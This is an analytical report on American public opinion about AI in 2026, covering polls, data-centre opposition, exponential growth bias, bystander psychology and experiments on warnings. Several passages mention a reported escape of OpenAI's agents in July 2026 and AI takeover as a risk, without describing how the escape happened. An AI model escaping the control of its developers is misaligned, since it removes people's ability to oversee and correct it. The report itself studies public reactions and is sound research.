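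In December 2025, AP-NORC asked 1,146 adults to name up to five problems for the government to work on in the coming year. About seven in ten mentioned something economic, 44% immigration and 41% healthcare, according to AP-NORC's *2026* (2025). AI was missing from the published top ten specific issues, even though people could name five (AP-NORC, 2025). The tenth issue, taxes, drew 13%, so at most 13% can have named AI. That is a much looser limit than Gallup's, and the poll predates the warnings of 2026.

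AI doesn't appear to be more prominent elsewhere. Between March and October 2025, Gallup put its open question to about 1,000 people in each of 107 countries. Axios' *The economy is the world's most important problem, but not America's* (2026) reports that a median of 23% named the economy, more than twice the share for work, politics or safety, the next most common answers. The interviews ended before any of the 2026 incidents.

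Most issues do badly on open questions, so AI's low score on them doesn't show that people's concern about it is insincere. Gallup's *Healthcare Reclaims Top Spot Among U.S. Domestic Worries* found in March 2026 that 61% of Americans worried "a great deal" about healthcare, the most for any of the 16 domestic issues listed. In the same month, 3% named healthcare as the country's most important problem, or about one person for every 20 who worried a great deal about it. For AI in September, 38% were very concerned about human survival and 1% named AI as the top problem. That ratio is roughly 38 to one, though because Gallup rounded the 1%, it could be anywhere from 25 to about 75. The gap between concern and salience is probably unusually wide for AI, but a good part of it exists for other subjects too.

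### Where coders file a worry about AI

Pollsters sort thousands of spoken answers into the rows of a table, a job they call *coding*. A mother who says that AI will leave her son without work has named a technology, a jobs problem and arguably an economic problem. If Gallup's coders file her answer only under "unemployment/jobs", the technology row undercounts the people who brought up AI.

In the table, jobs never drew more than 3% between January and September, and technology never drew more than 1%. Even if everyone in the jobs category had been talking about AI, the two rows together would have stayed below 4% in every month.

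That limit covers only one of the categories where answers about AI could have been placed. "Economy in general" drew between 9% and 15%, and some of those answers could have been about automation. Others might be under the gap between rich and poor, or under other non-economic problems, which ranged from 2% to 9%. It seems unlikely that coders often put explicit mentions of AI in a vaguer category when one for technology was available, but Gallup would have to publish the answers themselves for anyone to check.

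An issue's rank also depends on how broadly the pollster defines each category. Napolitan News Service (2026) uses an AI tool to sort voters' open answers, and in May its category "Iran + Foreign Policy + War" included 26% of Republicans and 21% of Democrats. Gallup divides the same topics into three categories, which added up to about 9% in May. The two polls differed in other ways, including whom they interviewed, but part of the difference is that Napolitan combined topics that Gallup counted separately. A category combining AI, data centres, online privacy and social media might look considerably more important than "advancement of computers/technology".

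Blue Rose Research goes further, claiming in its slides that voters experience AI and the cost of living as one issue and see both as evidence that the economy is rigged for the elite. If so, some answers about prices partly reflect anger about AI, and no coder could separate the two. Blue Rose has a professional interest in this idea, since it recommends that Democrats campaign on the two together. More importantly, even if a person who says "prices" would agree about AI when prompted, AI did not come to mind unprompted, so her answer belongs under prices.

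### What changed between 2024 and late 2026

General concern about AI has barely changed in two years, although the technology has advanced a great deal. Pew found 51% of the public more concerned than excited in 2024 and 52% in June 2026. Quinnipiac found in March 2026 that 55% expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, and in September that 53% did. The Claude Mythos announcement, the escape of OpenAI's agents and the AI employees' open letter all came between those two polls, but none visibly changed the result.

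More specific questions give a different impression. PBS News' *The one issue where Republicans and Democrats are unified before the midterms* (2026) reports on a poll by AP-NORC and the University of Chicago in which Americans had become more concerned over the past year about AI's effects on the environment. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) found in September that 53% of Democrats, 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans thought the risks of AI were very serious. Asking how concerned people are can reveal a change that asking whether they are more concerned or excited misses, because someone who was already more concerned than excited would give the same answer after becoming more alarmed.

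AI seems to be growing more important to people, but from a very low starting point. In early 2026, Blue Rose Research ranked it 29th among 39 issues but found that its importance had risen more over the previous year than that of any other issue. Issues near the bottom have the most room to rise. The ranking is also a crude measure because it doesn't show how far apart the issues are in importance. The firm recruits through online panels, so its finding about the direction of change is more reliable than AI's exact rank.

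Gallup's series may show the same rise. All three readings of 1% came during or after a major disclosure. Gallup interviewed people from April 1 to 15, and Anthropic announced Claude Mythos on April 7. The July interviews ended on the 19th, two days before OpenAI disclosed its agents' escape, and the August and September readings followed that disclosure. One would expect this pattern if news about AI briefly made a few more people think of it, but the sampling error on a figure this small is nearly one percentage point either way, so a handful of respondents could have produced the same pattern by chance.

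Senior congressional staff, who follow public opinion for a living, did not expect AI to matter much in the midterm elections of November 2026. Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026) asked them in April to pick the three issues that would matter most to voters. AI and data centres were picked by 6%, and inflation and the cost of living by 93%. EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026) describes an AP-NORC survey just before the vote that found the same order, with the economy and living costs still well ahead of AI.

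The parties had done little to help voters connect AI with a vote, and people worried about AI often couldn't tell which candidate would act on their concerns. In July, 51% of adults told the Pew Research Center that they agreed with neither party on AI policy. AP-NORC found in September that 23% trusted the Democrats more to handle AI, 21% trusted the Republicans more, and 39% trusted neither.

### Data centres

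Voters had much firmer views about what they wanted from politicians on data centres, the large buildings full of computers that train and run AI models. Kiley, Shepard and colleagues (2026), in *With Americans in a Sour Mood, Democratic Voters Are More Engaged*, report that 61% of voters disliked elected officials who support building data centres in the area, and 8% liked them. Even among Republican voters, 44% disliked such officials and 14% liked them.

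Data centres were a major factor for over half of voters in November, though not the most important issue, according to exit polls reported in CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026). Large majorities, nationally and in every close Senate race, opposed having a data centre built in their own community. Opponents mostly voted for Democrats, but most Republicans also objected and still voted Republican, so other considerations evidently mattered more to them.

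The exit poll's "over half" is not directly comparable with the 1% in Gallup's September reading, because the exit poll named data centres and Gallup did not. Voters readily call an issue important when the question names it. In Pew's survey a few weeks earlier, 84% called the economy very important to their vote, 68% healthcare and 57% foreign policy, although only 5% had named healthcare and 4% foreign policy in its open question in July. If "major factor" and "very important" mean about the same to voters, data centres were roughly level with foreign policy, which is high for a type of building that few people outside the industry had an opinion about a few years ago.

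Data centres plausibly made AI matter to people in a way that abstract risk had not, because they are visible and local. Each has an address, an owner and a construction date, and a county board can refuse it permission. Residents have no similar local decision to contest when the concern is superintelligence. Hazardous waste sites differ from radon in much the same way. Data centres also make it easier to vote on the issue, since residents can tell which candidate wants one on the edge of town without having a theory of AI.

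But opposition to data centres may have little to do with AI. People object to the noise, water use and electricity demand of large industrial sites whatever goes on inside them, and many of the same voters might have fought a warehouse or a steelworks. If data centres had brought AI readily to mind, Gallup's technology row would probably have risen more clearly by September, or at least the rows that might include complaints about power and water would have. "Energy" stayed under 0.5% in both August and September, and "environment/pollution/climate change" stayed at 1%. People may also not see a local dispute as a national problem, so those who are furious about a proposed site could still answer Gallup with immigration or prices.

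Party loyalty also seems to influence opposition to data centres. Among voters, 75% of Democrats and 44% of Republicans disliked officials who support local data centres, a gap of 31 points. The gap was 22 points on AP-NORC's question about whether AI is developing too quickly, and seven points on Pew's June question about concern and excitement. Data centres have probably given people a political way to express worries about AI, but the figures do not show how much of the opposition began as worry about AI. Comparing people near a proposed site with similar people elsewhere, before and after the proposal, would test this much better than any national poll.

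### The issue-attention cycle

In "Up and Down with Ecology" (1972), the economist Anthony Downs proposed that public attention to most domestic problems rises and falls in five stages. At first the problem may alarm experts, but the public pays little attention. Then dramatic events suddenly alarm the public, and people are very confident that society can fix the problem. In the third stage, they learn how much a solution would cost and who would have to give something up. Interest then gradually declines as some people become discouraged, others feel threatened and others get bored. In the long final stage, attention returns only in brief bursts, though any agencies and laws created when interest was high continue to operate.

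The cycle can run its course even if the problem doesn't improve. Downs wrote that it was most likely to affect problems that hurt a minority, come from arrangements that benefit most people or a powerful few, and lack lasting entertainment value. AI fits the first two conditions fairly well so far, since few Americans have lost a job to it and many find it useful. The third is more doubtful, because news about rogue software easily holds an audience.

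AI in 2026 doesn't fit neatly into any of Downs's stages. The low figures on open-ended questions look like his first stage, when experts are alarmed and the public is busy with other things. But 73% of the public are concerned about human survival, so they have in some sense discovered the problem, though without the optimism Downs expected to come with discovery. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, and in AP-NORC's poll the most common view was that neither party could handle AI well. Downs expected awareness, alarm and attention to arrive together, but the AI figures show that people can be alarmed for years without paying much attention.

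Downs's theory fits data centres better. He expected pollution to hold public attention for longer than most problems because people could see it and blame a small number of wealthy culprits. People can also see a data centre and blame the wealthy technology company behind it, but they can do neither with misaligned AI. The theory would then predict that interest in data centres will fade once voters learn what they would lose by refusing them, such as tax revenue or construction jobs, but one election is too little evidence to test this.

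The environment, Downs's own example, drew 1% or less in every Gallup reading from January to September 2026. This may be the long twilight he described, since concern about the environment has certainly not vanished. But the theory does not specify how long any stage lasts or what threshold ends it, so almost any series of figures can be made to fit it afterwards. A fairer test would be to predict that mentions of AI will jump after a major incident and then fall within a few years even if the danger does not. The incidents of April and July produced at most a slight, brief rise in mentions.

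### Is worry finite?

Perhaps people rarely name AI when polls ask open questions because they are already too worried about other things. In 1991 the psychologists Patricia Linville and Gregory Fischer suggested that people have a limited capacity for dealing with emotional events, and Elke Weber later applied the idea to climate change as the *finite pool of worry*. If the idea is right, worry about one hazard should fall as worry about others rises, and a public anxious about prices and a war with Iran would have little capacity left to worry about AI.

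COVID-19 was a severe test of the idea that people have a finite pool of worry, since a new hazard suddenly frightened almost everybody. Darrick Evensen and colleagues (2021) surveyed the same 1,858 British residents in April 2019 and June 2020, and found little sign that the pandemic had reduced their concern about climate change. Matthew Sisco and colleagues (2023), a team that included Weber, found that people who worried more about COVID-19 also tended to worry more about climate change, which is the opposite of what a finite pool of worry implies. They also found that Twitter posts about climate change became less common during the pandemic, so their results favour a finite pool of attention instead.

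Gallup's monthly figures from 2020 fit this distinction. Between February and the first half of April, the share of Americans who rated the economy as poor rose from 9% to 39%, and the share who thought it was getting worse rose from 33% to 74%. Yet the share who named an economic issue as the country's most important problem rose only from 11% to 13%, presumably because the pandemic was now the first thing that came to mind.

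Some concerns displaced others in answers to the same question in 2026. "War in the Middle East" rose from under 0.5% in February to 8% in April, and economic problems from 25% to 32%, while immigration fell from 20% to 11%. The war doesn't explain why so few people named AI, however, because technology was already below 0.5% in January and February, before the war began.

The total amount of worry also varies more than it would if people had a fixed pool of it. Word & Brown's *Healthcare Tops U.S. Domestic Concerns as Overall Worry Declines, Gallup Finds* (2026) summarises Gallup's survey of how many people worry a great deal about each issue on its list. The average across issues was 43% in 2026, compared with 38% at the onset of COVID-19. Among Republicans it had fallen from 53% in President Biden's last year to 30%, while Democrats averaged 51%. Some Republicans were no doubt expressing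 satisfaction with the new government more than reporting how much they worried. Still, if the pool were fixed, other worries should have replaced the ones that faded, and among Republicans they evidently did not.

If people's attention is more limited than their capacity to worry, more frightening warnings could raise Quinnipiac's 73% without changing Gallup's 1% much. A person can start worrying about AI without worrying less about anything else, but when asked what matters most, she will usually give only one or two answers. For AI to be among them, it has to displace prices, immigration or the government itself, which affect people or appear in the news almost every day.

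## Experiments on judging fast growth and reacting to warnings

When pollsters ask how fast AI will advance by 2030, most people who rarely think about AI will guess by intuition. Polls record these guesses but don't explain them. Experiments can help explain them, because researchers can give everyone the same figures, change one detail for half of the participants and compare the answers. Few of these experiments concern AI, and the best-established ones are about pollution, loans and a virus.

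### Exponential growth bias

*Exponential growth bias* is the tendency to underestimate a quantity that grows by a constant percentage, by treating its growth as closer to a straight line than it is. In 1975, Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria published what seems to be the first experiment on it. In a typical task, people saw a pollution index that had risen over five years from 3 to 7, 20, 55 and 148, and estimated its value five years later. The index nearly triples each year, so the correct answer is about 22,000. It was not unusual for two-thirds of participants to give estimates below a tenth of the correct figure. Neither an explanation of exponential growth beforehand nor everyday experience of things that grow this way improved the estimates.

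*Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data points* (Wagenaar and Timmers, 1978) describes the error with a simple model. People multiply, but by too small a number. If a quantity grows by a factor of e^b in each period, they continue the series as if the factor were about e^(βb), where β is typically below 0.2. Someone with a β of 0.2 expects five years to bring only as much growth as one year actually does, and would put the pollution index at about 400. Showing people more of the series did not improve their answers.

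Stango and Zinman (2009), in *Exponential Growth Bias and Household Finance*, found that American households with a stronger bias borrowed more and saved less, even after allowing for many other differences between households. Their earlier paper, *Fuzzy Math, Disclosure Regulation and Credit Market Outcomes* (2007), describes how they measured the bias. A 1983 national survey asked people to imagine buying $1,000 of furniture and repaying the dealer in 12 monthly instalments. People estimated the total they would repay, and then the interest rate that total implied. Someone who expects to repay $1,200 may well say 20%. The true annual rate is about 35%, because the borrower repays part of the $1,000 every month and so owes only about half of it on average over the year.

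Over 98% of respondents gave a rate that was too low, and the median error was 25 percentage points. When a sceptical colleague gave an updated version to 37 students in a finance class that had just covered the relevant mathematics, all 37 made the same mistake.

A law requiring lenders to calculate and state the annual rate protected borrowers, though it did not improve their intuition. Stango and Zinman found that the more biased households paid three to four percentage points more interest, but only on loans from finance companies after a 1981 reform had weakened enforcement of the law against those companies. On loans from banks, which regulators inspected regularly, the bias made no significant difference.

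### From a straight line to correct compounding

The furniture question is an imperfect test of the bias, since it takes several steps of arithmetic and some people may simply name whatever rate they think is normal. Levy and Tasoff (2016), in *Exponential-Growth Bias and Lifecycle Consumption*, make that criticism and offer a more direct measure. Their formula has one parameter, which moves a person from complete neglect of compounding to perfect accuracy. For a quantity that grows at a constant rate, the 2012 working paper by Levy and Tasoff gives it in this form:

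V = P × [(1 + αi)^n + (1 − α) × i × n]

P is the starting amount, i is the growth rate per period (0.1 for 10%), n is the number of periods, and V is the amount the person expects at the end. The parameter α runs from 0 to 1 and measures accuracy. When α is 1, the second term disappears, leaving P(1 + i)^n, which is correct compounding. When α is 0, the formula becomes P(1 + in), which grows in a straight line. Someone in between reasons as if only part of the interest earned further interest.

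To estimate α, Levy and Tasoff put ten questions to 569 American adults from a randomly recruited panel. In one, participants had to say what $100 would be worth after growing by 10% per period for 20 periods. The correct answer is $673, while adding $10 each period would give $300. Participants had a week to reply from home, could use a calculator or ask a friend, and earned up to 80 cents for each accurate answer. Even so, about a third had an α of zero, and 96% were below 1. The median was 0.6, which corresponds to an answer of about $400 on this question.

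More educated people did no better. For a second set of questions, the researchers showed a randomly chosen third of the participants a graph of $100 growing at the relevant rate, but this did not improve their answers. An α of 1 rather than 0 was associated with 55–90% more accumulated assets, though people who can handle compound interest probably differ from others in ways that income and education do not capture.

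Overconfidence may be part of the reason people don't get more help even though it is cheap, since people who don't suspect an error have no reason to look up the answer. In a laboratory experiment that Levy and Tasoff describe in the working paper, the average mistake cost participants $13.94, but they would pay only $5.76 for the correct answer.

### The same bias applied to AI's time horizon

One example is METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time. If a horizon of 27 hours doubles every 3.6 months, it doubles 3.33 times in a year and reaches 27 × 2^3.33, or about 272 hours. That is nearly seven weeks of full-time human work.

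Someone who projects growth in a straight line might instead extend the latest gain. The horizon rose from 13.5 hours to 27 over the previous 3.6 months, and adding another 13.5 hours every 3.6 months gives 72 hours after a year, which is less than two weeks of work. The formula gives somewhat higher figures for biased people because, even at an α of 0, it assumes that they know the current growth rate and only fail to compound it.

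| Expected time horizon, in hours | After 3.6 months | After 1 year | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct doubling (α = 1) | 54 | 272 | 27,648 |
| Median American (α = 0.6) | 54 | 165 | 3,077 |
| No compounding (α = 0) | 54 | 117 | 297 |
| Repeating the last gain of 13.5 hours | 40.5 | 72 | 162 |

The table illustrates the bias and is not a forecast, since the doubling could slow down or stop next month. The error would matter more to a student than to someone planning the next quarter, because it grows over time. The correct doubling answer is nearly four times the straight-line answer after one year, and about 170 times after three years, the length of her degree.

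The size of the error also depends on the time period used to state the growth, because shorter periods mean more compounding to neglect. A British payday lender advertised its loans at 1% a day, which sounds tolerable but compounds to 3,778% a year. Levy and Tasoff found that about three-quarters of people correctly work out growth over a single period, when there is nothing yet to compound, so people who hear that the horizon is growing "about tenfold a year" should make no compounding error over one year. Over three years, a person with an α of 0 would still be badly wrong, but would expect about 760 hours instead of about 300.

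### What makes people's estimates better

Researchers have had more success changing how they present growth than teaching people about it. In *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth*, Timmers and Wagenaar (1977) inverted the series so that the numbers fell instead of rising. For example, a growing population can be expressed as a shrinking amount of land per person. People extrapolated the inverted series considerably better, though only about a quarter of those who saw numbers rather than graphs did so correctly.

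People also underestimate exponential growth less when it is described in doubling times. Schonger and Sele (2021), in *Intuition and exponential growth*, asked people to estimate the spread of an infectious disease. They told one group that cases were growing by 26% a day and another that cases doubled every three days, which is almost the same rate. The correct answer was close to a million cases in both. The median answer was 15,000 in the first group and 256,000 in the second, and 90% of the first group underestimated, compared with 67% of the second. When growth was slower, at 9% a day or a doubling every eight days, the bias was smaller but doubling times had the same advantage.

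Both groups did even worse when Schonger and Sele asked how many cases people would avoid by slowing the spread from the faster rate to the slower one. Slowing it would prevent nearly all of the million cases, but the median answers were 8,600 and 82,000. People who underestimate growth will also underestimate the benefit of slowing it early, so the bias may weaken support for precautions in two ways.

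Charts can help people judge exponential growth if they use a *logarithmic scale*, on which each equal step up the axis multiplies the quantity by the same amount. Exponential growth then appears as a straight line. *Anticipating trajectories of exponential growth* (2021) describes an experiment in which 122 people each extended 20 epidemic curves. Their predictions were far too low on ordinary scales, especially when the epidemic was well advanced, but close to correct on logarithmic scales, where they more or less just had to extend a straight line. Accurate predictions do not necessarily show that they understood how the epidemic would affect a hospital.

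The study most relevant to warnings, *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing* (Lammers, Crusius and Gast, 2020), also tested whether better estimates change opinions. It consisted of three online experiments with Americans in the second half of March 2020. In the first, participants guessed the total number of US coronavirus cases on each of the previous five days. Their average guesses rose in almost a straight line, too high for the first three days and too low for the last two, and understated the growth by 45.7%. Conservatives understated it more than liberals did. Participants had missed the acceleration, but they were not simply unaware of the virus, since they overestimated how common it had been at the start of the week.

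In the second experiment, half of the participants read three extra sentences, which said that US cases were doubling every three days and warned that people tend to forget that the spread speeds up. Their guesses came closer to the true curve. In the third, everyone was told the current number of cases and the doubling time and predicted the total 15 days ahead. Half of them first wrote down four intermediate estimates, three days apart, which raised their final estimates by 173%. In both experiments, the participants who received help also supported social distancing more.

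Lammers and colleagues note that earlier attempts to correct the bias had mostly failed. They suggest that people learned more readily about a threat that was in the news and could kill them. That seems plausible, but the effects on support were statistically modest, with p-values of 0.019 and 0.024. Participants who had just read that others fail to grasp how fast a virus spreads could also have guessed which opinion the researchers would prefer.

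A higher estimate was not necessarily a better forecast. Five doublings in 15 days would have multiplied cases by 32, but US cases grew by much less over the following two weeks because the doubling time lengthened. The exercise taught people to extrapolate a trend correctly, but they could not learn from it how long the trend would last.

### Whether experts share the bias

Training gives limited protection against the bias. The 37 finance students had just studied the mathematics they got wrong, and Lammers and colleagues cite earlier research that found the bias among people with more mathematical knowledge or relevant experience. Nothing suggests that AI developers have better intuitions about growth than finance students.

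Experts are less likely to rely on those intuitions, however. An AI researcher who wants to know where METR's trend leads can read it off a logarithmic chart or work it out with a calculator. Experts' advantage may therefore be mostly that they have seen the trend and know to do the calculation. They also risk the opposite mistake of extending a curve beyond the point where something slows it down. Someone who expects 72 hours next year because she believes all booms end is making a forecast that may be right. She shows exponential growth bias only if she accepts the doubling time and still arrives at 72.

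This makes it hard to say how much of the gap between public and expert timelines comes from the bias. Exponential growth bias would explain why the public and Anthropic's staff largely agreed about AI's present abilities but not about 2030, because its effect is zero at the start and grows with time. Ignorance of the trend would also explain this, as would a considered belief that progress will slow. People in the experiments misused a growth rate or a series of figures they had been given, whereas most Americans have probably never seen METR's figures. Measuring α and AI timelines in the same people would help separate these explanations, particularly if half of them saw the trend first.

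### Other people's calm

People deciding on a career rarely extrapolate from a series of numbers and are more likely to look at what others in their position are doing. In 1968 the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley published the classic experiment on how this can go wrong. They asked male students at Columbia University to wait in a small room and fill in a questionnaire, and smoke began to enter through a vent in the wall. The researchers waited up to six minutes for the students to leave and report it, by which time the smoke was thick enough to obscure their vision.

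| Who was in the room | Who reported the smoke |
|---|---|
| One student alone | 18 of 24 students (75%) |
| One student and two actors who ignored the smoke | 1 of 10 students (10%) |
| Three students, none of them actors | At least one student in 3 of 8 groups (38%) |

The last row is the most surprising. If each of three students had been as likely to act as a student on his own, all three would have stayed put in under 2% of groups (0.25 cubed), so about 98% of the groups should have reported the smoke. Those who stayed in the room had decided that it wasn't a fire. They explained the smoke as steam, vapour from the air conditioning or even a "truth gas" to make them answer the questionnaire honestly, and generally didn't say afterwards that they had been afraid to act.

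Psychologists call this *pluralistic ignorance*. Each person hides their uncertainty while checking how the others react, so to each of them the others appear unconcerned. It differs from *diffusion of responsibility*, in which people recognise an emergency but expect somebody else to deal with it. The smoke experiment cannot fully separate the two, and some students may just have been afraid of looking foolish.

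Treating other people's calm as evidence can be reasonable. Suppose a student sees smoke and thinks there is a 50% chance of a fire. He also thinks any one person would raise the alarm 75% of the time if there were a fire and 10% of the time if there weren't. If two other people have independently judged the smoke harmless, his estimate should fall to about 7%. The reasoning fails if they have made no judgement and are waiting to see what he does. Their calm is then almost no evidence, but he can't see the difference.

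The original groups were small, and later research supports a weaker version of the result. In a 2011 review, Peter Fischer and colleagues combined 105 comparisons with more than 7,700 participants in total. Most of the comparisons used other kinds of emergency. People were less likely to help when others were present, but the effect was moderate, and it was smaller when the situation was clearly dangerous. Richard Philpot and colleagues later studied security-camera footage of 219 street disputes in Britain, the Netherlands and South Africa. At least one bystander intervened in nine out of ten disputes, and intervention was more likely when more people were there. The presence of others seems to suppress action mainly when nobody is sure what is happening, whereas in a fist fight that is usually clear.

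AI is much more like the smoke. The student choosing a degree can see that her friends are enrolling as planned and that her parents are still paying into a pension, but not how many of them have privately wondered whether it makes sense. Polls could correct her impression, but people see their friends every day and rarely read polls. The comparison is imperfect because the Columbia students had only a few minutes, and the right response was obvious and easy. The student choosing a degree has months to ask her friends what they think, but even if they all turn out to be worried, she has no obvious way to respond.

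### Warnings and beliefs

If people stay calm because nobody speaks up, a persuasive speaker should be able to raise their concern. On March 11, 2026, Nate Soares, later a critic of the AI employees' open letter, gave a talk at Harvard based on the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He spoke for about 13 minutes, discussed objections with Greg Kestin of Harvard's physics department for 35 minutes, and took questions. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports how the audience viewed the risk before and after the event.

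Attendees estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment if companies could develop it largely unimpeded, choosing from seven ranges. Of about 180 people present, 89 answered both times. Their median answer rose from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range, which overstates the shift, because the average rose only from 50.5% to 56.9%. Twenty-nine people moved to a higher range, six moved to a lower one and 54 did not change their answer.

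Newcomers changed their estimates the most. Of the 15 people who had previously heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them, with an average rise of 12 percentage points. None of the ten self-described experts raised their estimates, and two lowered them. The groups had started with similar estimates, so the newcomers were not simply catching up. Kestin and Soares suggest that experts may have been better able to appreciate the objections. It is just as likely that they had already heard all the arguments, and two people are too few to support a theory.

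The event had no control group, so it is impossible to tell how much of the change came from the arguments, from spending an hour on the subject, or from a sense of what the speaker hoped to hear. Anonymous polling reduces that last problem but doesn't remove it. The attendees had also chosen to come to a talk about extinction, and their median estimate on arrival was about 50%, compared with 5% among AI researchers asked a similar question in a 2023 survey. Forty people answered only the first survey, and some of them may have left unconvinced. The second survey came straight after the discussion, so it could not show whether the change lasted.

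In *Automatability of Occupations, Workers' Labor-Market Expectations, and Willingness to Train* (2023), the economists Philipp Lergetporer, Katharina Wedel and Katharina Werner report a better-controlled experiment, in which they surveyed people in Germany about their own jobs. On average, workers underestimated how automatable their occupation was, especially those in the most automatable occupations. The economists then told a randomly chosen group the actual figure for their occupation. These workers became more concerned about their professional future and expected more change at work than the others did.

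Because assignment was random, the difference can be attributed to the figure itself. Kestin and Soares could not establish this for the talk. The figure was also specific to each worker's occupation, unlike general warnings about AI.

### Warnings and policy views

Belief in a risk and support for a policy can change independently. At Harvard, 93% of the matched respondents agreed before the talk with the 2023 statement calling extinction risk from AI a global priority, and 96% agreed afterwards. The share who strongly agreed rose from 73% to 85%. Someone can agree with the statement without favouring any particular law, or knowing of one.

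In *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025), Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang randomly assigned American adults to read that experts expected transformative AI by 2026, 2030 or 2060. An earlier date did little to change when people expected job losses, or how much they supported policies such as retraining and a universal basic income.

This result is a problem for the view that people plan late because they expect AI to arrive late. If that view were right, a warning that AI will arrive in two years should have much more effect than one about the 2060s. But participants may not have believed the forecast just because the survey mentioned it, in which case the experiment is little evidence of how they would act if they expected AI by 2026. It does suggest that publicising experts' shorter timelines will not, by itself, make the public expect AI sooner.

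People may respond more to the kind of harm AI could do than to when it might happen. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested 18 short messages about AI with 1,063 Americans in October 2025, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and human extinction. Each person saw four messages at a time, picked the most and least compelling, and repeated this 15 times with different sets. This method, called *maximum difference scaling*, stops people from rating everything highly. Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Messages about extinction did worst overall, though people aged 18 to 24 ranked them fourth.

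Trippenbach and colleagues want to mobilise the public to demand regulation, and they conclude that extinction is a poor theme for doing so. They suggest this is because people avoid thinking about death, misjudge exponential growth and have no personal experience to relate to an AI takeover. Their test could not distinguish between these explanations, because a message about jobs differs from one about extinction in all three respects. Wording also mattered because each theme had only three messages, and one odd line about an AI therapist lowered the result for the whole mental health theme.

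The method measures only how the messages compare with one another, so one of the 18 would have come first even if none had moved people. Average appeal may also be the wrong thing to measure, because campaigns depend on the small number of people who write letters and attend meetings. A message that changes the lives of 5% of people but leaves the rest unmoved could produce more activity than one that everybody finds mildly persuasive. Trippenbach and colleagues acknowledge that many of those who now work on extinction risk responded to such a message.

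Even warnings about jobs, the winning theme, may not lead to political action. In the focus groups that Trippenbach and colleagues describe, people cared a great deal about jobs but rarely connected the danger to their own job with politics. They often saw retraining or protecting their position as their own responsibility. A warning about jobs could therefore lead someone to retrain without making them any more likely to vote on AI.

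### Warnings and behaviour

In the German experiment, workers in highly automatable jobs became about five percentage points more willing to take further training after learning how automatable their occupation was. This considerably narrowed the gap between them and workers in safer jobs, who had been more willing to train despite needing it less. But the economists measured only willingness, and enrolling is harder because it takes up evenings and sometimes costs money.

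People usually do less than they say they intend to. In 2006 the psychologists Thomas Webb and Paschal Sheeran reviewed 47 experiments that changed people's intentions about things such as exercise and smoking, and measured what they then did. The effect on behaviour was a little over half the size of the effect on intentions. At that rate, very roughly, two or three of the five extra workers in every hundred who were willing to train would actually do so.

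A field experiment on pensions measured how much people actually saved. Gopi Shah Goda, Colleen Flaherty Manchester and Aaron Sojourner sent information about retirement saving to thousands of University of Minnesota employees. Some also received projections of what extra contributions would be worth by retirement, so they did not have to work out the compounding themselves. In results published in 2014, these employees raised their contributions by about $85 a year more than a control group that received nothing. That is a small average increase, and it includes a minority who made substantial changes and a majority who made none.

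The Minnesota employees were also unusually well placed to act on a warning. They already had an account and a form with instructions for paying in more, and nobody disputed that saving more would leave them with more money. A student who hears that AI may soon do a programmer's work has no such ready-made way to respond.

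## What workers, students, employers and investors have done about AI

Few people have an obvious way to prepare for AI, but many have had to make expensive decisions as warnings about it increased. Since 2022, students have chosen degrees, employers have decided whom to hire, and investors have lent money for 30 years. These choices are harder to fake than poll answers, but they are also harder to interpret because tuition fees, government deficits and the end of a hiring boom influenced them too.

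### What workers fear

Hartley, Jolevski and colleagues (2026), in *The Labor Market Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence and Job Loss Fears*, surveyed about 25,100 American workers in six waves between December 2024 and March 2026. They asked workers to estimate the chance, from 0 to 100%, that they would lose their job to generative AI within two years. Earlier waves put this question only to people who used AI at work. In the March 2026 wave, which also put it to people who did not, the average answer was 20%. Workers who used generative AI in their jobs averaged 25%, and those who did not averaged 18%.

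Among workers who did not use AI in their jobs, 53% put the chance below 5%, but the group's average was 18%, so the rest must have averaged about 36%. Most of these workers therefore see little danger, and the average is higher because a large minority sees a great deal. Some of the higher answers may not be carefully considered, since people often say "50%" when they have no idea.

The 20% also looks too high compared with workers' estimates of losing a job for any reason. In 2024, workers told the Federal Reserve Bank of New York that they had a 13% chance of losing their job over the next 12 months, fairly close to the actual rate of 16%. Hartley and colleagues compare these one-year figures with their own two-year figure. Over two years, 13% a year comes to about 24%, so AI would have to cause most of the job losses that workers expect. Workers may have become more fearful by 2026, but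 it seems at least as likely that naming AI in the question raised their estimates, as it apparently did in Blue Rose Research's poll on family job losses.

Workers who use AI more are more afraid of it. An extra ten hours of use a week was associated with fear that was 3.2 percentage points higher, even among people of similar age and education in the same broad occupation. The more fearful users were more likely to use AI for programming (17%, against 13% of the less fearful) and much less likely to use it for writing (34% against 49%). Hartley and colleagues suggest that workers who watch AI do the core of their job learn that it could replace them, whereas those who use it to draft emails only get through them faster. Fear could also lead to more use, since workers who expect layoffs have a good reason to be seen using AI.

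In a spring 2026 Anthropic survey of about 9,700 Claude users, by contrast, those who most often handed Claude whole tasks were the most optimistic about their pay and job security. These users were mostly enthusiasts (about 30% had computing or mathematical jobs, and only 12% were women), and the share of tasks someone delegates is a different measure from hours of use. Still, the result suggests that getting to know AI does not always make people afraid of it.

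### Whether the jobs have gone

To find out whether AI was already costing people their jobs, Hartley and colleagues used a method called *difference-in-differences*. Suppose advertisements for paralegals fell by 10% after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and advertisements for roofers fell by 7%. A weak economy could have hurt both, so only the extra three points are possible evidence of an effect of AI on paralegals. The economists did this for about 85 groups of occupations at once, by estimating

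y = a + d + β × (exposure × after)

Here y is the outcome for one occupation in one month, such as the number of job advertisements. The term a accounts for lasting differences between occupations, and d for anything that affects all of them in the same month. "Exposure" is a score for how much of an occupation's work could be done in half the time with a language model, without loss of quality. "After" is 1 from December 2022 and 0 before. The coefficient β measures how much more the outcome changed in exposed occupations. This difference is AI's effect only if outcomes in all the occupations would have moved in parallel without ChatGPT.

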